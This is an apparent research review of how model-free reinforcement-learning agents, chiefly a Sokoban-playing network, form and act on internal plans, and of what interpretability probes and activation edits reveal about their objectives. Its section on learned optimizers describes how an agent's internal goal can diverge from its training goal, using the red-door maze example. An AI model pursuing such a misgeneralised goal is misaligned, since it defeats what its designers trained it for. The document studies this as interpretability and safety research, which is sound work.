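# Internal plans in agents trained without a world model, and what they show about objectives

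## What would it mean for a model-free agent to plan, and why would that bear on its objective?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by letting it act and rewarding it for the results. The agent can be a single neural network that takes in a picture of a game and puts out a move. Nobody programs a method for thinking ahead into such a network, but researchers have found patterns of activity inside a few of them that represent future moves. These patterns match what the agent will do many steps later, and altering them changes its behaviour. The two main cases are a small network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the move-choosing network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero.

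The finding interests people who work on AI safety because planning looks like a sign of having a goal. An agent that chooses between possible futures presumably chooses by some standard, and that standard may differ from the one its designers used in training. How strongly planning suggests a goal depends a lot on what "planning" means and on what the networks are doing.

### Learning with and without a model

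At each time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward, which is just a number. The standard vocabulary appears in the paper that introduced the Sokoban agent, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. A policy turns the history of observations into a probability for each available action. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

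G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect if it keeps following its current policy. Guez and colleagues trained a network to output both a policy and an estimate of value. Training adjusts the network's weights to make an action more likely if the return that followed was higher than the estimate, and less likely if it was lower. The training objective is whatever this process pushes the weights towards, which here is the expected return.

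Agents of this kind are either model-based or model-free. A model-based agent has a component that predicts what its environment will do, and it uses those predictions to plan. The usual example is MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019). MuZero has three learned functions. The first turns past observations into an internal state. The second takes an internal state and a hypothetical action, and predicts the next internal state and the reward. The third gives a policy and a value for any internal state. A hand-written procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses these functions to try out sequences of hypothetical actions, running 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. MuZero then picks an action in proportion to how often the search visited it. Without being given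 the rules, it matched the strength of AlphaZero, an earlier program that had them. Because MuZero's designers wrote the search, they know that it plans and that predicted rewards and values guide its planning.

A model-free agent has no such component. Reward alone shapes a network that maps observations directly to a policy and a value. But "model-free" describes how people built and trained the agent, and a large enough network might still develop something that functions as a model because that earns more reward. A result from MuZero hints at this possibility. When Schrittwieser and colleagues cut its search in Atari to a single simulation, so that the policy network alone chose moves, it still played well, and they suggested that the policy had learned to internalise the benefits of search. This could mean that the network searches, or only that it has learned which moves a search usually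 selects.

(Leela's network is a borderline case. Its developers trained it, much as AlphaZero's developers did, on games and move choices that a tree search produced. The network on its own, though, has no built-in component for simulating chess, so the same question arises.)

### What counts as planning

Guez and colleagues used behaviour to judge whether an agent can plan without an explicit model. They argued that a planning agent should generalise across a huge range of situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better when given extra time to think. They tested the effect of extra time with what later papers call thinking steps, which are time steps where the agent sees the same observation again and its chosen action has no effect. To argue for ignoring the mechanism, they asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network because of its internal workings if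 it imitates a planning program almost perfectly.

Whether an agent plans probably matters little for predicting how well it will play, but a great deal for questions about its objective. This is because an agent that has memorised responses and one that compares outcomes can make the same moves in familiar situations but different moves in new ones.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) gave more precise definitions in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, which is a very weak notion because every agent will go on to do something. Their stronger notion is a causally represented plan, which must meet two conditions. First, a simple model m must be able to predict the agent's later action a from the network's current internal state z and a situation s that the agent may face at a later step, so that a ≈ m(z, s) with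 good accuracy. Second, if someone modifies z, the agent's later actions must change in the way m predicts.

Search, as they define it, requires still more. The agent must generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the plan with the highest value, though the evaluation may be rough and rely on rules of thumb. Look-ahead falls between having a plan and searching. It means using represented future moves, possibly along only one line, to choose the present move. A chess player who plays a queen sacrifice because she sees that it forces mate in two has looked ahead, but to search she would have to work out several continuations and compare the resulting positions.

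In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) defined planning slightly differently. They required an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be guided by them when it acts. They dropped the usual requirement in reinforcement learning that the agent consult an explicit world model, which would rule out model-free agents by definition. As they point out, their definition is close to those used in other fields. Classical AI treats planning as a search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal state, and neuroscientists have defined it as selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes.

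Evaluation is the hardest of the three conditions to establish. Suppose an agent drafts a route, drops it on meeting a wall, and drafts another. It has arguably evaluated the first route, so it meets the conditions in Bush and colleagues, but it never compared two routes to rank them, which search requires in the sense of Taufeeque and colleagues. This difference in definitions is part of why, working on very similar Sokoban agents, Bush and colleagues saw something resembling search, while Taufeeque and colleagues reported in 2024, with low confidence, that they had found no explicit search.

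### Sokoban

Sokoban takes place on a grid of walls and open floor. The standard levels in this research measure 10 by 10 squares, including the outer wall, and have four boxes and four targets. The agent moves up, down, left or right. If it moves into a box, it pushes the box one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way, in which case nothing moves. The agent wins by getting every box onto a target.

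The game is hard because the agent can push boxes but never pull them. To push a box to the right, the agent has to stand on its left. A box in a corner has walls on two adjoining sides, so the agent can never get behind it to push it out. A box against a straight wall can slide along the wall but can't leave it. If a box can no longer reach a target, the level is lost, though the agent may make another hundred moves before time runs out.

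Some mistakes don't involve walls. Bush and colleagues designed levels in which one box sits next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target first blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable, even though it looks like progress. The agent must first push the near box out of the way, which makes sense only if it takes later moves into account.

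Memorising levels doesn't help much, because new ones rarely repeat. In *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017) used a program to generate a new level for every episode, and fewer than 0.7% of 40 million levels were repeats. A standard model-free agent of the time solved under 60% of levels after a billion steps of training.

The reward in the agent that Taufeeque and colleagues trained is −0.1 for every step, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and +10 for finishing the level. Solving a typical training level takes about 30 steps, which earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points before discounting. Ten wasted steps cost a full point, as much as one box on a target brings in. Training also used a discount factor of 0.97, so that a reward 30 steps away counts for only about 40% of its face value. Both features favour short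 solutions. (Guez and colleagues, and Bush and colleagues, give the step cost as −0.01, which would make the pressure from that source ten times weaker. The −0.1 figure applies to the agent whose internals researchers have mapped in most detail.)

This reward is useful for studying objectives because it combines a final goal, partial credit along the way and a time penalty, and because in levels like the corridor ones the partial credit encourages the wrong moves. An agent could learn to care about any mixture of the three components, or about none of them as such.

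### Probes, edits and patches

The Sokoban agent is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), a network with a grid-shaped memory that holds a set of numbers for each square of the board. The network updates these numbers, called activations, several times before each move. Activations have no labels, so researchers need ways to find out what they represent.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to extract a chosen piece of information from the activations. One probe in Bush and colleagues predicts, for each square, whether the agent will later push a box off it and in which direction. There are five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. For each answer k the probe learns a list of weights wₖ and computes a score from the activations g at that square:

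lₖ = wₖ · g

The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. It has only 160 weights, one for each pairing of 32 activations with five answers, which is too few to solve Sokoban by itself. Bush and colleagues also trained probes on the raw picture of the board. If these probes had done as well, the first probe's success would have shown nothing about the network.

Even a very accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information it extracts. Suppose some activations encode that a box is next to an empty target with nothing in the way. The agent will probably push the box onto the target soon, so a probe can predict the push from those activations, even though they describe only the current board and contain no plan. A layer may also contain information that has no effect on later computation. Taufeeque and colleagues, following earlier work by Kenneth Li and colleagues,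 argue that to show the network uses the information, one has to change the activations so that the probe's output changes, and then observe the behaviour changing to match. In Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments, a probe for the agent's future steps scored 72 out of 100 on F1, a measure that balances misses against false alarms, but edits based on it changed the agent's action as intended only 7% of the time on average.

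Activation editing is the name for this kind of intervention. In the simplest version, which Bush and colleagues used, the researcher adds the weights wₖ to the activations at a square while the network is running, which makes the network represent answer k more strongly there. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the smallest edit that would do the job. If p is the probe's weight vector for the desired answer and h the current activations, the new activations are

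h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

The edit raises the probe's score to a chosen level α if it was below α, and otherwise leaves the activations alone. If α is too low, the edit does nothing. If it is too high, the edit pushes the activations to values that never occurred in training, and the agent starts to act at random. A good experiment therefore includes a control, such as an edit of the same size in a random direction. An edit that reroutes a box ten moves later is much harder to explain without a plan than one that changes only the next move, which may have worked by acting directly on the output.

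Activation patching doesn't require a prior guess about what the activations encode. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, such as a chess position and a copy with one pawn shifted so that the best move no longer works. The researcher then reruns the first input, replacing the activations at one chosen place with those from the altered input. If the network's output changes a lot, the output depends on something stored at that place that differs between the two positions. Repeating this at many places maps where the important information is. Patching alone doesn't establish what that information means, because each patch carries over everything that differs between the two runs at that place, so the interpretation depends heavily on how well the researcher chose the altered input.

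### Optimizers inside networks

The link from planning to objectives comes mostly from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "that is explicitly represented within the system". Training is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches for good weights. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, that network is called a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses to choose between outputs is its mesa-objective, or internal objective.

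The definition concerns internal structure, so good performance doesn't show that a system meets it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle because people optimized it to, but it runs no search and represents no objective. Similarly, a Sokoban network that solves nearly every level might be a mesa-optimizer, or it might be a large bundle of learned heuristics, rules of thumb that map features of the board to moves without working out consequences. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a behavioural objective, the one an observer would infer from what the system does. Every system has one, including a bottle cap, so inferring one doesn't settle whether an internal objective produces the behaviour.

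"Risks from Learned Optimization" warns that an agent's internal objective may differ from its training objective. Once training ends, the network's output depends on its own workings, and the training objective no longer affects it. The paper gives the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where all the doors happen to be red. An agent with the internal objective of reaching red things would earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it might navigate skillfully to the furniture.

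Hubinger and colleagues also gave a reason to expect training to produce optimizers at all. Suppose an environment has N versions, each of which needs its own policy, and training has a total of P bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. Spending f(x) bits yields a network that can do x bits of optimizing for itself, afresh, in whichever version it meets. The remainder gets spread over all N versions as ready-made heuristics. Each version then receives

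(P − f(x)) / N + x

As N grows, the first term shrinks and the second doesn't, so building a network that does its own optimizing becomes more advantageous. The argument is weaker for Sokoban than its millions of levels suggest, because the levels don't need wholly separate policies. Heuristics such as "keep boxes out of corners" work in nearly all of them. Hubinger and colleagues call their analysis a toy model with questionable assumptions. They make a stronger claim about chess, which is that a plain model-free agent that learned to play it well would plausibly have to do something like tree search internally, and would then be a mesa-optimizer.

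A weak point in the argument is its assumption that search gives a system a coherent objective. Hubinger and colleagues thought this assumption reasonable, but acknowledged in a footnote to the same paper that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having such an objective.

### Three readings of a discovered planner

Suppose a network passes the tests: probes find representations of its future moves, and editing those representations redirects its behaviour. At least three accounts of its objective are still possible.

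One possibility is that the network has an explicit internal objective, meaning that some quantity in its activations scores possible outcomes and the planning machinery chooses whichever scores best. MuZero works like this by design. This is the only one of the three possibilities that clearly fits the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer. If it is right, researchers should be able to locate the score and check that rejected plans get lower scores than chosen ones. In the best case, they could change only the scoring, and the same machinery would pursue something else.

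The criterion may instead be implicit in the planning machinery. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how the Sokoban network builds its routes. The routes grow a few squares at a time from the boxes and the targets, so a short one usually connects before a long one does. The agent therefore tends to take short routes, although nothing in its plan represents length. This preference can be used to predict behaviour, but there is no score to look up or overwrite, and the preference could fail whenever a longer route connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues still conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, because they see a learned value function in the strength of its route activations. They describe a mesa-optimizer more loosely than Hubinger and colleagues did, as an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning. Whether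 the network also meets the stricter definition depends on how explicit an objective has to be, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged in their 2019 paper that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists.

On the last account, look-ahead is one influence among many learned heuristics. A chess network might choose a move by adding up contributions from a represented line of play, familiar patterns of pieces, and a general bias toward certain kinds of move. The look-ahead would be genuine and would affect the output, but the other contributions would outweigh it in some positions. Such a network need not rank outcomes consistently across positions, and there might be no good answer to what its objective is. This account can be tested in positions where the represented line and the heuristics favor different moves.

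The red-door worry is most serious on the first account, because a capable planner could keep pursuing a wrong objective in new surroundings. If the criterion is implicit, one would expect stranger and more local failures that reflect quirks of the network's mechanisms. A network guided by a mixture of influences might play worse in unfamiliar positions without pursuing any particular goal. The same account needn't fit both the Sokoban and chess networks, and a single network could fit one account when choosing a box's route and another when deciding which box to move first.

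## What shows that the Sokoban agent forms plans and acts on them?

The first evidence came in 2019, when Guez and colleagues inferred from the Sokoban agent's behaviour that it was probably planning. Nobody had looked inside its network at that point. Since then, two research groups have extracted future moves from the network's activations and changed the agent's route by editing those activations.

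### The network

The DRC receives a picture of the board. Two convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights around every square, convert it into a grid of features. The grid goes to a stack of three ConvLSTMs, recurrent layers with a separate memory for each square. At each square, a ConvLSTM stores 32 numbers (its cell state) and outputs another 32. Each time it runs, it uses the square and its eight neighbours to compute how much of the old memory to keep and what to add.

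Before every move the network runs through the whole stack three times. One run is a tick, and the name DRC(3,3) stands for three layers and three ticks. If s is the content of all the memories, i is the encoded picture and f is one run through the stack, then the memory after time step t is

sₜ = f(f(f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ)

Each of the three layers has its own weights, which stay the same at every tick, so the network can apply a single procedure repeatedly. The memory also carries over from one move to the next, so a computation can continue across several moves. After the last tick, a fully connected layer of 256 units turns the grid into a score for each action and an estimate of value.

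Each ConvLSTM layer takes in only adjoining squares, so information spreads by one square per layer, or nine squares per move. The exception is that each layer also receives averages and maxima over the whole board, which can signal that something is present but not where. Nothing in the design is specific to boxes, routes or search, although the grid gives the network an obvious place to store facts about each square.

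The network has 1.29 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Taufeeque and colleagues trained one for two billion steps on 900,000 levels, and it solved 99.3% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. Bush and colleagues trained another for 250 million steps, using a symbolic description of the board instead of a picture, and it solved 97.3%.

### Behaviour that suggested planning

Earlier researchers had tried to get model-free agents to plan by building the structure of a planning method, such as a search tree, into the network. Guez and colleagues used a network without any such structure and checked it for the signs of planning they had proposed.

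After 20 million steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 80% of new levels, while the next best network in the comparison solved 25%. After a billion steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99%. Two networks with built-in planning structure, one of them tree-shaped, ended at 56% and 57%.

To test generalisation, Guez and colleagues trained agents on only 10,000 levels, repeated many times, and compared their success on those levels with their success on new ones. The gap was 6.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 points for DRC(1,1), a smaller network with one layer and one tick. When agents trained on four boxes were tested on seven, the success rate fell by 3.5 points for DRC(3,3) and 18.5 points for DRC(1,1).

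These results could come from planning or from a large stock of good heuristics. A plain feedforward network with no memory solved 96% of levels. DRC(3,3) might also generalise better than DRC(1,1) for reasons unrelated to planning, since it has about 300,000 more weights and does about three times as much computation.

The effect of extra time is harder to explain without planning. Guez and colleagues gave the agent up to ten thinking steps at the start of each level, and it then solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels. It saw nothing new during those steps, so the gain must have come from the extra computation. Extra computation doesn't help every recurrent network, because one with an ordinary LSTM memory, not arranged as a grid, showed no such improvement.

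(The medium levels are a selected group. Guez and colleagues kept only levels that a trained DRC(1,1) had failed ten times while they wiped its memory at every time step. These are presumably levels where it helps to carry a computation over from one step to the next. For the hard set, they kept levels that a trained DRC(3,3) had failed ten times.)

### Thinking and pacing

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test on their own DRC(3,3). Six thinking steps raised the share of medium levels solved by 4.7 percentage points. More steps brought no clear further gain, and beyond 16 the success rate dropped slightly. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues reported the same 4.7-point gain from showing the network the first observation ten times. The difference between six and ten steps hardly matters, because the success rate is roughly flat after six.

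Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions. In levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but failed without them, its typical mistake was to push the first box onto a target about four steps too early. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the same project, reports that with the extra thinking steps the agent placed the first three boxes later and the last one sooner. A box on a target earns a point immediately, so the extra thinking shifted the agent from earning quick points towards finishing the level.

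Even when the agent isn't forced to wait, it sometimes delays by walking in a loop back to where it started without touching a box. Each step carries a 0.1-point penalty, so we would expect training to eliminate these loops unless they earn back at least the points they lose. Taufeeque and colleagues collected 13,702 of them on medium levels and found that most began within the first five steps, before the agent had committed to much.

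They call such a loop a cycle, and they then used a probe for the future direction of boxes to see what happens to the plan during one. They paired each step of a cycle with a step at the same point in an episode where the agent wasn't cycling. On hard levels, the probe's predictions had an F1 score of 51 out of 100 at the start of a cycle and 68 at the matched steps. The score then rose 60% faster during cycles than outside them, by 0.96 points per step against 0.60. The predicted routes also grew faster during cycles, by 2.03 squares per step against 1.37.

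The agent tends to pace when its plan is poor, and the plan improves while it paces. But the 60% figure may overstate the benefit of pacing, because the matching was by time step rather than plan quality, and a poor plan has more room to improve.

Experiments that replace the cycles with waiting don't have this problem. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the cycles that would otherwise have occurred in the first five steps. Taufeeque and colleagues also gave the agent N thinking steps when it was about to begin a cycle of N steps. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the path it would have taken after the cycle for at least 30 further steps, the median length of a solution on ordinary levels.

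In another test, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the reward. They trained new agents with a fifth action, staying put, which carried a penalty of 0.05 to 0.1 points, while the penalty for an ordinary move stayed at 0.1. The smaller the penalty for staying put, the more often the agents did it, but the total number of steps they spent staying put or walking in circles remained about the same. This is good evidence that the loops function as delays and that the walking itself serves no purpose. It doesn't show what the delay is for, which depends on the evidence from the probe. The change also lowered the share of medium levels solved from about 70% to 60%.

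Pacing only on some levels fits the agent's rewards. Solving a level instead of failing it is worth very roughly 20 points before discounting: 10 for finishing, one or two for the remaining boxes, and about 9 in step penalties that the agent avoids by finishing before the time limit. The agent already solves 99.3% of ordinary levels, so even if waiting fixed every remaining failure, it would gain about 0.14 points per level on average, while six steps of waiting would lose 0.6. Training should therefore favour an agent that waits when its plan is bad and otherwise moves right away.

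It is unclear how the agent tells these cases apart. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in the middle of a cycle had an F1 score of only 31, compared with 13 for always answering yes, so the network apparently has no simple internal marker for cycles. Perhaps the agent wanders until its half-built plan favours one push strongly enough.

### Reading future moves from the activations

Bush and colleagues had to decide what to look for before they could train a probe. They reasoned that what happens on a square in Sokoban depends on the squares next to it, so a network with a grid-shaped memory might store its plan as a map. They picked two facts about each square:

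- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will step onto the square again before the episode ends and, if so, from which direction it will next do so.
- **Box push direction:** whether, and in which direction, it will next push a box off the square.

Each has five possible values, the four directions and "never". The board alone doesn't determine these values, because two agents might solve the same level in different ways. Bush and colleagues therefore had to label the squares after their agent had finished each episode.

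They trained their probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others, with separate probes for each of the three layers. The smallest probe sees the cell state at only one square and uses the same weights everywhere on the board. A larger version sees a block of three by three squares. Since the right answer for most squares is "never", a probe could be highly accurate by always giving that answer. Bush and colleagues therefore computed an F1 score for each of the five values separately and averaged them. Averaging the scores that they list for the individual values gives these results, out of 100:

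| What the probe predicts | Squares seen | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 1 | 80 | 86 | 85 | 23 |
| Agent approach direction | 9 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 46 |
| Box push direction | 1 | 87 | 93 | 87 | 25 |
| Box push direction | 9 | 94 | 95 | 94 | 52 |

A probe given one square of the raw observation is a weak baseline, because its only input is whether the square holds a wall, a box, a target and so on. A probe given nine squares is a fairer comparison, but it still scores only about half as well as the probes on the network's memory. Giving the memory probes nine squares instead of one adds just a few points to their score. The network has evidently computed something about each square's future and stored it at that square.

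Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network instead stores its plan as a list of moves, such as left, left, up. They trained probes on the whole cell state to predict the agent's actions up to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes, but did only slightly better than similar probes trained on the raw observation. If the network has a plan, it looks more like a map with arrows than a list of moves.

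Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on their own network, using only hard levels. Their probe for box directions correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. A heuristic that maps the current board to the next action does not need information about a push 50 steps away.

### Watching the plan change

If these representations are a plan, they should improve with more computation. Bush and colleagues gave their agent five thinking steps, or 15 ticks, at the start of 1,000 episodes and applied the probes after every tick. In all three layers, the predictions of the agent's path and the boxes' routes became steadily more accurate over the 15 ticks.

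The score measures how well the represented plan matches what the agent then does, so an agent that settled firmly on a bad plan would also score well. Results on the corridor levels, where the agent has to move the near box aside first, link the change in the plan to success. Bush and colleagues built 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths: 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares. To solve at least half the levels of each length, the agent needed zero, one, two and three thinking steps respectively.

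A network that extends a path square by square would need more time for a longer corridor, while one that applied a fixed rule, such as "don't block corridors", would have no obvious reason to. Bush and colleagues observed this kind of extension with their probes. At first the agent's represented path led straight into the near box. During the thinking steps, another path grew back from the far end of the corridor. When this second path reached the entrance, the agent changed its plan for the near box and pushed the box aside.

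Bush and colleagues also altered levels in the middle of an episode. When they added a wall across a planned route, the agent's plan shifted to a different route over the next few steps in all five of the examples they show. When they removed a wall to open up a shorter route, the agent switched to it in three examples and kept to the old route in two. They conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and stops working on them. That would be a sensible way to save computation, but it would also mean that the agent doesn't always compare its plan with the best one available.

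Evidence from the course of training supports the same conclusion. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many extra levels out of 1,000 it could solve when given five thinking steps. Copies in which the probes scored poorly gained little from thinking, and the gains became reliable only once the representations were well formed. The copies that gained from thinking were also the ones whose plans improved during it. But the representations and the ability to benefit from thinking both develop early in training, when much else is changing, so I wouldn't put much weight on this correlation alone.

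### Changing the plan

The most important experiments involve editing the agent's plan. Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels in which the agent can take a short or a long path to the region with the boxes, and another 25 in which it can push a particular box along a short or a long route to a target. They rotated and reflected each level to get 200 of each type. The agent takes the short route when its plan isn't edited.

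Their edit had two parts. At every step they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent had made that first move or push. An edit counted as successful only if the agent went on to solve the whole level by the long route. As a control, they made the same edits with vectors from untrained, random probes, scaled to about the same size. The success rates, in percent, were:

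| Edit | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | Trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's path | Random probe | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route | Trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route | Random probe | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The trained vectors did much better everywhere, but random vectors also worked surprisingly often. Their results varied widely from one random probe to the next, with standard deviations above 30 points for the agent's path. Presumably some random vectors disrupt the short route enough that the agent abandons it, which leaves only the long route. The edits to a box's route in the third layer give the cleanest comparison because random vectors almost never worked there.

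When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" part of the edit, success rates fell much further for the agent's path than for the box's route. It seems that the agent's path depends heavily on which squares the network has ruled out, while an arrow at a box can be enough to redirect the plan.

Making an agent take a longer route is, in a sense, making it play worse, and many other changes to a network would also do that. Bush and colleagues avoided this objection in a further experiment by trying to help the agent instead. They made 200 more corridor levels, none of which the agent could solve without thinking steps, and tried to supply by hand the part of the plan that it would have worked out with more time. In one version, they marked the near box as about to move out of the way. In another, they marked only the corridor entrance, as a square that the agent would step onto.

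Both versions enabled the agent to solve levels that it otherwise always failed. Marking the entrance worked best in the second layer, where it was highly successful, and marking the box worked best in the third. The entrance result seems to me the most telling in the study. The edit concerned where the agent would walk, and the agent responded by pushing a box in a different direction, which it had to do to make that walk possible. A vector that merely triggered a particular action would not have this effect, so the network must combine the parts of its plan and adjust one to fit another.

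### Why the other team's edits worked less often

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harsher test. They took situations from the hard levels, at many different points in an episode, and tried to change the direction of the next move to each of the alternatives. Edits based on the box-direction probe changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of about 24,000 attempts, against 7.1% with the agent-direction probe. (Probes for which box or which target comes next had even less effect.)

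They noticed that edits often failed when the new direction would have left a box stuck, for example against a wall it would later have to leave. They therefore also computed a best-case score. For each of about 8,000 situations, they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without creating an obvious dead end. This raised the score to 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent.

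Most of the increase in the best-case score could come from having three tries. If each try worked 49.3% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of the three would work 87% of the time. For the agent-direction probe, the same calculation gives 20%, almost exactly the reported figure. The network may well resist pushes into dead ends, which could explain the failures, but these two numbers don't establish that it does.

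Several differences between the studies help explain the gap between 99% and 7%:

- **The levels.** Bush and colleagues built levels with two workable routes, so their edits only had to tip the balance. In a hard level most alternatives to the planned move are bad, and everything else in the network's memory favours the original plan.
- **The extent of the edit.** Bush and colleagues suppressed the entire short route and repeated the edit at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the square where the box or agent currently stood. As they point out, the activations at other squares then still contained contradictory information.
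- **What the agent was doing.** In the levels designed for editing the agent's path, the agent has a long walk ahead of it before it reaches any box. In ordinary play it is often pushing a box, and Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2025 that the network's representation of the agent's path affects the next action only when it isn't pushing one. Their tests included both situations, which dragged down the score.
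- **The quality of the probes.** A probe gives weight to anything that helps it predict, including activations that merely go along with the plan. In 2025 the same team edited the individual channels that carry the plan, and the best-case score for the agent's path rose from 20.7% to 53.2%. For boxes it rose only from 82.5% to 86.3%.

The two teams also used different networks and different editing formulas. Taufeeque and colleagues report that adding a probe's vector, as Bush and colleagues did, isn't enough to produce an effect on hard levels, and that they needed a more precise method.

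The scores suggest that the plan for the boxes mainly drives behaviour, and that the agent's own path fills in the walking between pushes. Bush and colleagues reached a similar view by looking at the plans themselves. Mistakes were more common in the agent's path than in the boxes' routes, and were mostly in stretches where the agent wasn't pushing anything. This fits the game, where nearly all of the difficulty is in the order and direction of the pushes. Editing the agent's path can still redirect the boxes, as it did at the corridor entrance, but in ordinary play the plan for the boxes mostly seems to shape the agent's path.

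### When the edits stop

Taufeeque and colleagues found that when they forced a worse plan on the network and then stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. In one almost empty level, they used the box-direction probe to impose a roundabout route for a box during the first four steps, and the agent followed it. When they stopped editing on the fifth step, the agent switched to a direct route.

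The result was different in another level, where the agent could reach a box equally well by going around either side. Without any edits, it took three steps to the right, returned to the start and went left. A single edit on the first step, in either direction, was enough to make it go all the way around that side. So the network can keep an edited plan for many steps, even as new observations come in, but it drops the plan when a better route is available.

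This could mean that the network compares routes and rejects the worse one. Taufeeque and colleagues partly suggest a more modest explanation. They edited only one square at a time, so parts of the original plan remained elsewhere on the grid, and the network may have rebuilt the plan from these once the editing stopped. The network also receives the board again at every tick, and might rebuild short routes from it regardless of what its memory contains.

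The researchers' edits changed what the agent was about to do, but not the sort of route it tends to settle on. Whatever makes it favour short routes that reach the targets remained, and was strong enough to undo the edits. This preference could be a score that the network assigns to each route, or just a result of the way routes grow. To find out which, one has to look at how the network builds routes.

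## How does the Sokoban network build a plan and choose between routes?

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, a version of their path-channels paper, looked for the planning mechanism in the network's weights. A probe shows what a network represents in the situations where researchers apply it, but the weights are the same in every situation, so a mechanism found in them should operate on every Sokoban level. The team worked out what the activations of its own DRC(3,3) represent and how they influence one another. They explain only part of the network, but describe in some detail how a route for a box starts and grows, what stops it, and why it wins or loses against another route.

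### What the channels represent

The 32 numbers that each of the three layers outputs at a square are known as its hidden state. One can take the same number from every square and lay the results out as a map of the board. Such a map is a channel, and the network has 96 of them. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel by eye and sorted them into seven groups:

| Group | Channels | What a strong activation at a square means | Edit score |
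|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave this square in the channel's direction | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of two or more of the directions above | – |
| Grid next action | 4 | The agent is here and is about to move in the channel's direction | 98.9% |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The agent's next move, repeated across the whole board | 99.7% |
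| Entity | 8 | Mostly, that there is a target here | – |
| No label | 21 | Unclear | – |

The 59 channels in the first three groups are the path channels. (In some of them a strongly negative number marks a planned move, and many of the maps sit a square or two off from the board. The description below ignores both complications.)

People can read what they hope to see into a map, so the team checked the labels with linear regression. They predicted each channel's activations from the current board and the future movements of the agent and boxes. For the box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real activations, compared with 0.21 when the regression used only the current board. For the agent-movement channels, the figures were 0.51 and 0.13. The correlations aren't higher partly because the channels also represent routes that the network later drops.

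The edit scores come from 10,000 moves in standard levels. The team edited the channels in each group according to their labels, and the score is the share of moves on which the edit made the agent take a different action that the team had chosen. The next-action channels score near 100%, as expected, because they pass the move almost directly to the output. Their scores show where the plan turns into a move, but an agent with no plan could also have channels like these.

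A map with one arrow per square can't record both moves when one box has to cross a square going right and another has to cross it later going down. The network has separate channels for these moves: short-term ones for moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term ones for moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. Seven of the 20 box-movement channels are long-term. In this example, a long-term down channel becomes active at the square well before the first box gets there. After that box has crossed, the activation passes into a short-term down channel.

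The network turns its plan for the boxes into the agent's next move in several stages. A box-down channel feeds an agent-down channel one square higher, because the agent has to stand above a box to push it down. The agent-movement channels then extend the agent's own path. The grid-next-action channels pick out the direction at the agent's current square, the pooled channels spread it over the board, and the final fully connected layer outputs the move.

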